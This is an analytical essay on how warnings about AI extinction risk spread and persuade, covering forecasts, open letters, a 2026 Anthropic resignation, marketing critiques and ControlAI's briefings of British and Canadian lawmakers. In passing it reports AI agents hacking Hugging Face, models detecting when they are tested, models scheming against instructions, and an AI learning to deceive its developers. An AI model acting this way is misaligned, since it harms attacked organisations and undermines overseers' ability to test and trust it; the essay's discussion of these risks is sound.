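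Lazar responded much as the sceptics in the 2023 project said they would. He had known the arguments for years and changed his view when working systems made part of them concrete, but only about as far as those systems seemed to justify. He is one person, though, and newspapers have little reason to interview experts whose opinions stayed the same.

Nathan Lambert, formerly a senior researcher at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, also changed his mind, but about the technology. He hadn't taken seriously Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would take over software engineering, but he now lets AI write all his code. He credits people in AI safety with remarkable foresight but warns that being right about recent technology doesn't make their more speculative predictions true.

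The tournament supports Lambert's warning, since its more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the others. A correct forecast of what AI can do is evidence for the first step in the argument for extinction, but it is much weaker evidence about whether systems will have dangerous goals or escape control. Someone who gave each of the four steps a 60 per cent chance would put the chance of extinction at 13 per cent. If rapid progress led them to raise the first step to 90 per cent, the total would rise only to 19 per cent.

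Sara Hooker, who used to work at Google DeepMind and now runs an AI start-up, objects to putting numbers on AI risk. She asked where Evan Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent came from. She thinks much of the discussion lacks precision and that such predictions don't help.

*Big bang, low bar* replies to part of this by comparing AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. They had no large trials to calculate the danger from. People who manage risks often have to use rough and disputed expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice.

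This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore a risk until someone can measure it, but it doesn't answer Hooker's question. The Challenger engineers could point to a part they expected to fail in cold weather, and their managers could examine their reasons for expecting this. An expert who hears only "10 per cent" can't tell which step in the reasoning to check, or what the speaker would count as a reason to lower the estimate.

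## Who delivers the warning

Few people can check the argument that AI could cause human extinction, so they judge it partly by who is making it. Evan Hubinger's 2022 warning in Berkeley went almost unnoticed, but a similar warning he posted in September 2026 had 42 million views within a week, according to *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026). By then he had a senior job at Anthropic, AI agents had attacked a real company, and a colleague had just resigned in protest.

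### Why people believe some speakers more than others

A costly signal is an act that people believe because it would demand too much of someone who didn't mean it. The economist Michael Spence described the idea in 1973, using education as his example. A degree could show employers that a graduate was able even if it taught nothing useful, as long as less able people found it too hard to be worth getting.

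Resigning from an AI company can show that a person's warning is sincere. Suppose a researcher who left would lose shares worth $1 million and gain publicity and job offers worth $300,000. Leaving would make them $700,000 worse off, so only someone who believed in the danger and valued warning the public at more than that would go. Outsiders could then infer that anyone who left was sincere. But if the publicity and job offers were worth $1.5 million, an opportunist would leave too, and the resignation would no longer be evidence of sincerity. Even a large sacrifice is evidence only of sincerity, since people also make large sacrifices for false beliefs.

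Testimony against interest is a statement that harms the person who makes it. American courts usually refuse second-hand reports, but they admit some statements so damaging to the speaker that no reasonable person would have made them without believing them. In 1966, the psychologist Elaine Walster and her colleagues tested whether arguing against one's own interest makes a speaker more persuasive to readers. A convicted criminal who argued that the courts should have more power persuaded people about as well as a respected official did, but he had little effect when he argued that they should have less. An AI executive who warns about his own product seems to be in the same position as the criminal who wants stronger courts. Critics reply that the warning serves the executive's interests, because fear of the product helps to sell it.

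Idiosyncrasy credit, a term the psychologist Edwin Hollander introduced in 1958, is the standing that lets a person hold an odd opinion without losing a group's respect. People earn it by being competent and following the group's norms, and use it up by breaking those norms. In a 1960 experiment, Hollander planted a very competent member in groups of engineering students. The groups followed his advice more readily if he began breaking their agreed procedures late in the session than if he broke them from the start.

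AI researchers already had great respect for Geoffrey Hinton when he left Google in 2023 and warned about the dangers of AI, because most of them relied on his decades of work. They had very little for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no degree and didn't publish in the usual venues, when he began to make similar claims. Persistence can partly make up for a lack of standing. In a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Serge Moscovici and colleagues, two planted members of a group of six called blue slides green. When the pair did this every time, the other four said "green" about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent when the pair were inconsistent.

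### Four open letters

People can also combine their standing by signing the same text.

| Statement | What the signatories wanted | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | more than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak | wide publicity, but no leading company announced a pause |
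| Extinction statement, May 2023 | to make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority | hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei | the president of the European Commission quoted it in a major speech |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | more than 100,000 people, including Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry | no government had imposed a ban a year later |
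| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development | more than 1,000 research staff at AI companies | Amodei and Altman used the same phrase in September |

The pause letter was several hundred words long and covered propaganda, jobs and loss of control as well as the pause. A long text gives people more to disagree with. Suppose 1,000 people consider signing, and each claim puts off one in five of those still willing to sign. A text with one claim would get 800 signatures, and a text with five would get about 330 (1,000 × 0.8⁵).

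People may also sign a long letter for different reasons. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, interviewed some of the early signatories of the pause letter. Relatively few were mainly worried about a threat to humanity, and many were more concerned about how fast AI companies were racing one another.

Altman and Amodei, who had not signed the pause letter, signed the 22-word extinction statement. It called the risk a "global priority" but did not commit them to a pause, a law or a budget, so they could sign it and continue their work. Their signatures were therefore a weak signal. Signatures from academics meant more, because their colleagues had thought the subject disreputable. The statement also let other researchers see that respected people shared their fears.

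A short text can be specific. The Statement on Superintelligence demanded a ban in about 30 words, and the heads of the leading AI companies didn't sign it. It stayed short by leaving out how to recognise a superintelligence in development, who would decide that scientists agreed, and how to enforce the ban.

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" knew more about current AI than most earlier signatories and had more to lose. But a company can hardly punish hundreds of its researchers at once, and the signatories had asked for a way to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”* quotes their aim to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The companies themselves signed a vaguer statement in late August. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026),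 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and more than 100 others called for collective action to prepare the world for superintelligence.

### From the Hugging Face attack to Amodei's essay

The events of September 2026 began with the attack on Hugging Face in July. According to a commentary on the progressive news site Common Dreams, OpenAI's agents carried out the attack over several days, and nobody noticed until Hugging Face raised the alarm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then reported other hacking incidents.

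Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the evening of 8 September and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030, and that executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press but admitted in private that they were afraid. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes. He said staff at Anthropic had, but they thought no one else would act responsibly, so they had to develop the technology first. He called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot that had made agreements between American companies more likely, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

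Less than 90 minutes later, Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10 per cent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems, added that the more senior staff were generally more worried. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano also saw a meaningful risk, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop".

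Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 15 September. X can count the same person more than once, and a view shows only that the post appeared on a screen. About 791,000 people liked it, or roughly one like for every 214 views.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. He argued that a group of agents no better behaved than those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman and Musk agreed publicly within a couple of hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the essay. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, did not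 support it. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

### Why the warning spread in 2026 and not in 2022

Hubinger's two warnings differed in almost every way except who gave them. In 2022 he was three years out of university, worked for a small non-profit and spoke to people who had come to learn about AI risk. La Nación reports that he explained how an AI might learn to deceive its developers, and guessed that it would kill people once it believed it could. A video of the talk was posted on an online forum. In 2026 he gave a probability, spoke for his colleagues as well as himself, and replied to a post that was already spreading quickly. His new job, the public mood, the recent incidents, the wording and the website may all have helped the second warning, and this comparison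 can't separate their effects.

Other comparisons narrow the possible explanations a little. The Hugging Face attack alone had not caused mass alarm, since most people in Engagious's August focus groups hadn't heard of it. High status and good timing weren't enough either. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that only days before Coxon resigned, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said AI was entering a frightening phase that might be hard to control. They could point to the same incidents and were far better known, yet the alarm spread after Coxon, an unknown 27-year-old, spoke. He was blunter and had just quit.

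Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew a much smaller public reaction than Coxon's in 2026. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares and changed its exit agreements. By the time Coxon resigned, agents had broken into real companies and more people were uneasy about AI. Hindustan Times describes Coxon as lighting a match to a pile of worrying developments, and the smaller reaction in 2024 fits that description.

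Organised help and luck also played a part. Coxon says he decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. A network of researchers at non-profits quickly spread his posts. Luck is harder to judge, but a 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts shows how much luck can matter. More than 14,000 people chose songs to download in separate online "worlds", where most could see what others in their world had chosen. The same song could be a hit in one world and do badly in another. One very popular post is therefore weak evidence that its author was especially persuasive.

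Researchers could use a survey experiment to separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the incident. They would give everyone the same warning and attribute it at random to a chief executive, a professor, a researcher who resigned before receiving any shares or one who resigned afterwards. To avoid deceiving anyone, they would need a warning that people of all four kinds had endorsed. Half of each group would also read about the Hugging Face attack. If the attack raised concern equally whoever the speaker was, the two effects would simply add up, but if it raised concern much more when the speaker had resigned, the combination would have an effect of its own. To learn about timing, researchers would have to repeat the experiment in later years.

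### Warnings as advertising

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, which made many people suspicious. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that a warning can be sincere and still be good advertising, because a company that needs enormous investment has to persuade people that its technology is powerful, and saying that it could end civilisation helps to do that. Serazio adds that Musk and others gave similar warnings in the pause letter of 2023, and that investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI.

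Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He uses Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on hype and creates more of it. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. His argument is about who benefits, so Coxon's assurance that his warning is "not a marketing stunt" doesn't answer it. Seymour also treats Hubinger's post as officially approved by Anthropic. If he is right, the post is weaker as testimony against interest, because Hubinger wasn't defying his employer.

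The objection is older than Coxon's resignation. The Straits Times article *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, from April 2026, notes that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous and later released it without harm. It also cites research going back to the 1940s in which speakers persuaded sceptical audiences better when they admitted the weaknesses of their case. An executive could therefore admit to dangers to seem trustworthy.

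Analysts and investors disagree about whether talk of extinction helps a company. Peck (2026) interviewed several for *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. Naveen Sarma of S&P said that the end of civilisation doesn't come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought that dangerous models might even help sales, since companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves. But the investor Paul Kedrosky said some feared that such talk would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute their shares. *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, in The Information, suggests that Hubinger's post could complicate Anthropic's listing.

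These are opinions, and nobody has measured the effect. Once the shares are trading, researchers could compare how their price moves after a prominent warning with how the shares of similar companies move on the same day.

Serazio's own research gives some evidence against the idea that companies use the threat of extinction to attract ordinary customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promised empowerment and efficiency, with AI helping to run a book club or write a child's fan letter. The companies apparently prefer to advertise AI as useful and familiar, though they may still find fear useful with investors.

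Another version of the objection is that the companies want regulation that would keep out smaller competitors. Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban on better models seems unlikely to help Anthropic, which earns money by selling them, although a ban could also stop rivals from catching up. The recent incidents don't look like advertising either. 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch discussion in which the editor Sean O'Kane said the incidents gave the impression that companies hadn't fully mastered their models.

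A warning can be true even when the people giving it profit from it. Vaccine makers earn more when people worry about flu, but flu does kill people. A financial motive is a good reason to check a claim with someone who doesn't share the motive.

### Coxon's money and his four months at Anthropic

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for about four months, and before that at OpenAI from 2023. The political scientist Ian Bremmer understated this when he expressed surprise that Coxon could be so certain after "six weeks on the job". Four months is still a short time to learn what senior colleagues privately believe, but Hubinger and Marks confirmed his account, so there is now good evidence that some senior safety staff at Anthropic fear extinction. There is less evidence for Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority, because no one has published a survey of the staff.

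Coxon told the news site Axios that he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop* that other researchers had resigned over safety, but had done so after years of work and had presumably kept their shares. This makes his resignation a stronger signal than theirs. It doesn't show that Anthropic had behaved badly. Coxon said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to do so later.

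He also kept his shares in OpenAI. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* describes a later conversation at Stanford in which the political scientist Robert Reich asked whether this damaged his credibility. Coxon agreed that it was "blood money" but said he liked money. A ban on better models would probably make the shares worth less, so they count against him only if the marketing critics are right that warnings raise AI companies' value. He also said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and might go back to an AI company. If one would take him back, he gave up less by resigning than it first seemed.

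Coxon had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and spent time among rationalists in London, so he was not a neutral engineer suddenly frightened by secret results. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets. He was not a campaigner either, since he worked on pretraining rather than safety and stayed in that work even after a friend told him it could be dangerous for the world.

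A single resignation also shows little about how many insiders agree. Suppose 5,000 researchers work at AI companies, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of resigning in alarm in any year even if the danger is negligible. At least one would resign in alarm in 99 per cent of years (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). The employees' letter is better evidence that many insiders are worried, although people could sign it without expecting extinction.

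### What the builders know

A Washington Post editorial quoted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* argued that AI developers have no "special knowledge" of what future machines will become or how society will adapt. The Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, co-founded an AI company, so the paper isn't a disinterested judge either. Its argument works better against some of the developers' claims than others.

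| Claim | Who can judge it best |
|---|---|
| Today's models, including unreleased ones, do unexpected things in tests | researchers at the companies |
| AI will soon do most AI research | researchers at the companies and outside forecasters, though neither can be sure |
| A superintelligence would have dangerous goals | nobody has one to study |
| Humans couldn't stop it | specialists in biology, computer security and defence, as well as AI researchers |

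Coxon had good evidence when he told Axios that models now detect when someone is testing them, because he saw it every day at work. Hubinger's 10 per cent depends on all four rows. Hubinger wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low but that he worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, which is the kind of prediction the Post had in mind.

The AI critic Gary Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon, but finds his description of the thinking inside the two companies plausible and disturbing, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. Marcus also says that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. An engineer may know exactly how well a model answers questions about viruses without knowing how hard it is to make a virus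 in a laboratory.

Seymour's objection concerns the third row. He says a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. When researchers say a model wants something, they are describing a regular pattern in its output, and he thinks it's a mistake to treat that pattern as a cause that could produce further goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can do harm whether or not their goals are real in his sense, but not that they would develop a lasting drive to survive.

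VandeHei and Allen reply to sceptics that it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen unreleased models, though they admit the warnings can't be validated. That access is a good reason to listen to insiders about what the models can do, but it gives them much less authority on whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. The Post's argument also applies to anyone confident that future machines will be safe, since they haven't seen those machines either.

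Outsiders may not have to rely on the companies' staff for long to learn about unreleased models. In September, Altman promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, as Amodei had proposed. If both keep their word, people without shares in the companies could check the claims about those models.

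## Briefing lawmakers

Lawmakers are harder to reach than most outsiders, because they must deal with every subject with little help. A British MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems. AI-risk communities have tried two ways to get lawmakers' attention. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, asks lawmakers in Britain and Canada to declare their concern in public, and has collected more than 100 signatures in Britain. In Washington, donors mainly paid for experts who gave advice in private. Neither approach has yet led to a law that would stop a company from building superintelligence.

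### How ControlAI approaches a lawmaker

Nobody at ControlAI had contacts in the British Parliament when its campaign began there in the autumn of 2024. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, explains how she got meetings anyway. At first she looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, so she started writing to people who had shown none. More of them agreed to meet than she had expected. If someone didn't answer, she wrote again, often several times, because she thought a reply depended on her email being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. Nobody got angry at the repeated emails, and some thanked her.

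The meeting lasts about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. García Martínez found that 80 to 85 per cent of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks. Many were glad they could ask what they called silly questions.

She first shows the lawmaker the 2023 extinction statement and its list of signatories, explains who Geoffrey Hinton is, and points out the heads of the leading AI companies. If she began by saying herself that AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker would ask why, and she thinks a policy adviser lacks the standing to answer convincingly. Once the lawmaker wonders why the signatories are worried, she explains that AI is trained, or "grown, not built", and that its developers understand little of how it works inside. She then says that companies are building agents that act by themselves, and describes an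 experiment in which AI models schemed against their instructions. She also points out that the makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft have to show that their products are safe before anyone uses them.

Then she asks the lawmaker to support ControlAI's campaign statement publicly. She judges the meeting by the answer, because parliamentarians are too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time. She also asks whether a colleague might be interested. Later meetings cover what supporters can do next, such as asking ministers questions or backing an amendment.

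García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she held more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026, of which 140 were introductory briefings. Parliamentarians attended 126 of the briefings, and only staff attended the other 14. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 per cent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 per cent. By the end of the period, more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the statement.

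### What she learned from the meetings

One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through her explanation to ask what to do about the problem. A person could go home "very aware", the parliamentarian said, and still not know how to act. García Martínez now mentions possible next steps much earlier. An MP knows whom to write to when a town needs more buses, but superintelligence can seem too big for any one lawmaker to affect.

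She found that a lawmaker's background, such as having studied computer science or having a child who works in technology, mattered more than their party, though she had expected the parties to react differently. She advises campaigners to give every party the same message, because lawmakers compare notes and will stop trusting anyone who tells them different things. She also advises them to decide in advance which parts of a policy they can give up. She tells them to accept a coffee even when time is short, to admit when a question is outside their expertise, and to wear a suit.

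Lawmakers raise some objections repeatedly. When they suspect that company bosses are exaggerating the danger to attract investors, she mentions academics who give the same warning and employees who were willing to give up shares to speak out. One parliamentarian said that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. She suggests responding by asking whether boards always work perfectly. A board may also be unable to enforce its decision, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

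This advice comes from one experienced person, and much of it would apply to a campaign about anything. She adjusts her pitch according to what seems to work, keeping about 80 per cent the same and experimenting with the rest. But she changes several things over time and meets different people each month, so she can't easily tell which change helped. A former policy worker, replying on LessWrong to her post *what we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, warned against talking points that ignore lawmakers' constraints. Persuading a lawmaker to raise the subject at all can be a success, even if they say less about its urgency than campaigners would like.

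### The word "extinction"

When ControlAI showed a draft of its statement to some MPs and staff, they all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez sometimes feared they were right, but she kept the word. She is willing to change minor things after a few complaints, but wants much more evidence before changing a message she considers central.

The 100 signatures show that the advice was wrong, at least in its strong form. They are weaker evidence that 100 parliamentarians believe AI may kill everyone, because an MP could agree with everything in the British statement and still think extinction very unlikely. The statement reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. They have done so, whether or not the risk is real. The only danger the statement asserts directly is that superintelligence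 "would compromise national and global security". It then asks the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems.

No one knows how many lawmakers would have signed a version without the word "extinction". The word did badly in the framing experiments, but those results may not apply to lawmakers, because the participants read only a few sentences, while a lawmaker spends 45 minutes with someone who can answer questions. ControlAI could find out by sending a statement that mentions only national security to a random half of the lawmakers it has not yet contacted, and the current statement to the rest.

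ControlAI's Canadian campaign is a harder test than its British one because its statement commits supporters to much more. According to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, the statement describes superintelligence as an extinction risk on a par with nuclear war and calls for Canada to negotiate an international ban with "trust but verify" enforcement. By November 2026, ControlAI reported briefing more than 135 Canadian lawmakers and gaining more than 40 public supporters, or about three for every ten briefed. This is close to the one in three who had signed in Britain by May 2025.

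The Canadian supporters include Liberals, Conservatives and senators. AI Governance Tracker lists one Bloc Québécois MP as signing for all the party's MPs, so the total depends on how one counts him. In Canada, ControlAI could mention dozens of British supporters from the start, an advantage it had lacked in Britain. Gabriel Alfour, who helped found ControlAI, told a Canadian House of Commons committee that extinction was the most urgent problem AI poses.

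### Why support can spread slowly and then quickly

García Martínez divides the British campaign into three phases. The first few supporters were the hardest to get, because nobody wanted to be the only one to sign something so odd. After about 10 had signed, the number grew steadily as she held more briefings. After 40 to 50, supporters started introducing her to colleagues, and each new signature took less work.

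The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model in 1978 that can explain such a pattern. In it, each person has a threshold, the number of other people who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will sign first, and someone with a threshold of 10 waits until 10 others have signed.

Suppose 100 people will each sign only after a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 signs, which is enough for the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 have signed. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first person would sign, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two signatures. An observer who saw only the results might conclude that one group was full of believers and the other of sceptics, even though their views are almost identical.

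A campaigner can get everyone in the second group to sign by persuading any one extra person. That makes two signatures, so both people with a threshold of 2 sign, and then everyone else does. This is a good argument for working hard on the first few supporters, though it fails if there are more gaps in the thresholds further along.

Another set of thresholds would produce García Martínez's three phases. In one example, 10 people in 100 would sign without waiting for others once someone had explained the subject, 30 have thresholds of 10, 11 and so on up to 39, and the remaining 60 all have a threshold of 40. ControlAI would have to find the first 10 by itself, which is slow. The next 30 would join one at a time, and the fortieth signature would be enough to bring in the other 60.

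Lawmakers can only respond to support they can see. An MP who is waiting for 10 others to come forward won't act if 30 colleagues are worried but haven't said so. García Martínez calls her aim "common knowledge", and sometimes she seems to mean only that many lawmakers know about the danger. In the strict sense, they must also know that their colleagues know. Publishing a list of names can achieve this in a way that a private briefing can't.

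Some evidence suggests that support spread between lawmakers. In an assessment on the EA Forum, lgonza and a co-author report that ControlAI had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, after just over 160 meetings. About 48.5 per cent of the lawmakers who had not signed before their meeting did so afterwards. That is at most about 80 people, so around 45 must have signed before a meeting or without one. ControlAI estimates that only 5 to 10 signed because of emails from constituents. Many of the others may have followed colleagues, though some may have simply answered an email from ControlAI.

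The timing fits the model less well. By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had met about 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had signed. That is about 25 people, or roughly 4 a month since November. The total passed 100 in December, so about 11 a month signed between May and December. From then until May 2026 it rose by no more than 25, or about 5 a month. Recruitment had slowed, although García Martínez wrote early in 2026 that the message was spreading faster and faster. That may be true of speeches and questions in Parliament. ControlAI may have put more effort into debates and amendments, or the parliamentarians who hadn't yet signed may have had high thresholds.

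García Martínez says that sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI also made lawmakers more interested over the same period, and that her pitch improved with practice. ControlAI could isolate the effect of colleagues' support by showing the list of supporters to a random half of the lawmakers it meets and comparing how many in each half sign.

### What the signatures changed in Britain

lgonza's assessment is the most detailed one available, but it is not independent. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on the draft. They disclose this and invite criticism. Much of their data also comes from ControlAI.

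They compared the campaign with eight others and call it among the fastest in recent British political history. Whether that is right depends on who counts as a supporter. ControlAI's 125 supporters include 32 members of devolved legislatures. The other 93 are split roughly evenly between MPs and members of the House of Lords, so only about 46 are MPs. The table uses lgonza's figures to compare MPs alone.

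| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | AI statement | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | a climate and nature bill | 192 | about 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | a referendum on EU membership | 87 | about 12 | 7.3 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | a motion for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

On this measure ControlAI is level with Zero Hour and well behind the People's Pledge and the Big Ask. But polls showed 61 per cent support for a referendum before the People's Pledge began, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask. ControlAI had about three people working on British lawmakers, few of whom had thought about its subject. The result is impressive for a campaign of that size, though not unusually fast.

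Parliament has discussed superintelligence more since the campaign began. The House of Lords held two debates, and in January 2026 its members repeatedly asked ministers whether the government would consider a ban. In March, 11 MPs from three parties backed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened many lives, national security or critical infrastructure. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the organisation worked on the proposal with the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The House of Commons had not debated it by early May.

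Sobel went further in September 2026, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the bill would ban AI systems able to damage national security by disabling or getting round the human authorities meant to control them. It would also restrict work that leads towards such systems, punish offenders with large fines or prison, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

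The bill will probably not become law. It is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher rather than the government, and such bills rarely get enough parliamentary time or government support. The Big Ask climate campaign had made more progress by a similar stage. The government announced its own climate bill about 18 months after that campaign began, and Parliament passed it two years later.

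Ministers hear much more from the AI industry than from ControlAI. lgonza's assessment counts 530 recorded ministerial meetings about AI with industry or its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. The assessment notes that this isn't a fair comparison of effort, because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, whose meetings don't appear in the records. But ministers matter most to Sobel's bill because they decide which bills get parliamentary time, and ControlAI has had less access to them than to backbenchers.

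ControlAI clearly influenced the amendment and the bill, since it helped write both. The effect of the signatures is harder to judge, because one willing MP is enough to introduce a bill. Nobody has compared the lawmakers ControlAI briefed with similar ones it didn't. ControlAI could do this by taking 200 lawmakers it has never contacted, briefing a random 100 first, and using the searchable public record to count how often each group raised superintelligence in Parliament over the next six months. The political scientist Daniel Bergan used a similar design in New Hampshire, where campaigners emailed a random selection of state legislators about a smoking ban. He found that the emails substantially affected their votes.

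### The quieter approach in Washington

In the United States, AI-risk communities at first relied more on advising policymakers directly than on public declarations. By 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of the money went through a small non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. A congressional office often has nobody with technical training, and a fellow paid from outside costs it nothing. The fellow can explain a bill, suggest questions for a hearing and recommend experts. Senator Chuck Schumer also held closed forums that year, where executives, researchers and campaigners advised senators.

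Private advice suits a cautious lawmaker, who can support safety tests without telling voters that AI might kill them. It also influences policy through details that few other people follow. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) saw signs of the community's influence in a Senate plan for AI that was mostly about innovation but included a section on risks. But he thought the community's early efforts had done nothing to slow AI companies down.

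The fellowships caused a backlash when reporters began to write about them. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen sceptical researchers in AI and biosecurity complained that effective altruist money was skewing the debate. One said people in Washington heard about existential risk so constantly that they took it for granted, often with little evidence. Other critics feared Congress would neglect rules for products companies were already selling.

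The researcher who complained about repetition refused to be named for fear of losing funding. The anonymity makes the claim hard to check, but the fear supports the worry about how much depends on a few donors. Outside funding for congressional fellows is not unusual, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. The objection is stronger when one donor with a firm view pays for many of the people advising on a single question.

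The network seems to have been less powerful than its critics feared. Congress has passed no major law on catastrophic AI risk, and many offices seem to have missed the network's message entirely. García Martínez quotes an American advocate, Mass_Driver, who visited congressional offices in late 2024 and early 2025. In at least five, people were surprised that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers, and the director of one district office asked for help explaining what a data centre is. The same advocate counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. A dozen or so fellows may have had little influence outside their own offices, even if they had a great deal within them.

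Secrecy also keeps a senator who hears a warning from learning how many colleagues share the concern, so private advice can't start the kind of spread that Granovetter described. The arrangement can look like a conspiracy when it becomes public. ControlAI has since brought its open approach to Washington. It claims to have briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, but most were staff. lgonza's assessment gives the figures as 18 members of Congress, plus staff from more than 90 offices.

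### The White House after September 2026

Until Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, many members of Congress thought of AI mainly as a dispute about unpopular data centres, Sanger and Volz reported in The New York Times. The resignation led Democrats and some Republicans to propose investigations. President Trump, asked whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, said he had none and that his concern was losing to China. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, called Coxon's warnings a coordinated media operation.

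Michael Garcia, who left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, said some officials wanted to do more but were afraid of getting ahead of the president. He said that when technology executives disliked a proposed policy, they phoned Trump, and the policy then changed or disappeared. If he is right, it would not be enough for campaigners to persuade officials, openly or in private. The only federal safety check at the time was a 30-day review to which companies could voluntarily submit new models. Models that anyone can download were exempt.

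At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and based largely on internal and external auditors. According to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026), Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". This may make it harder for campaigners to explain a ban on superintelligence, since it could sound like a ban on all AI.

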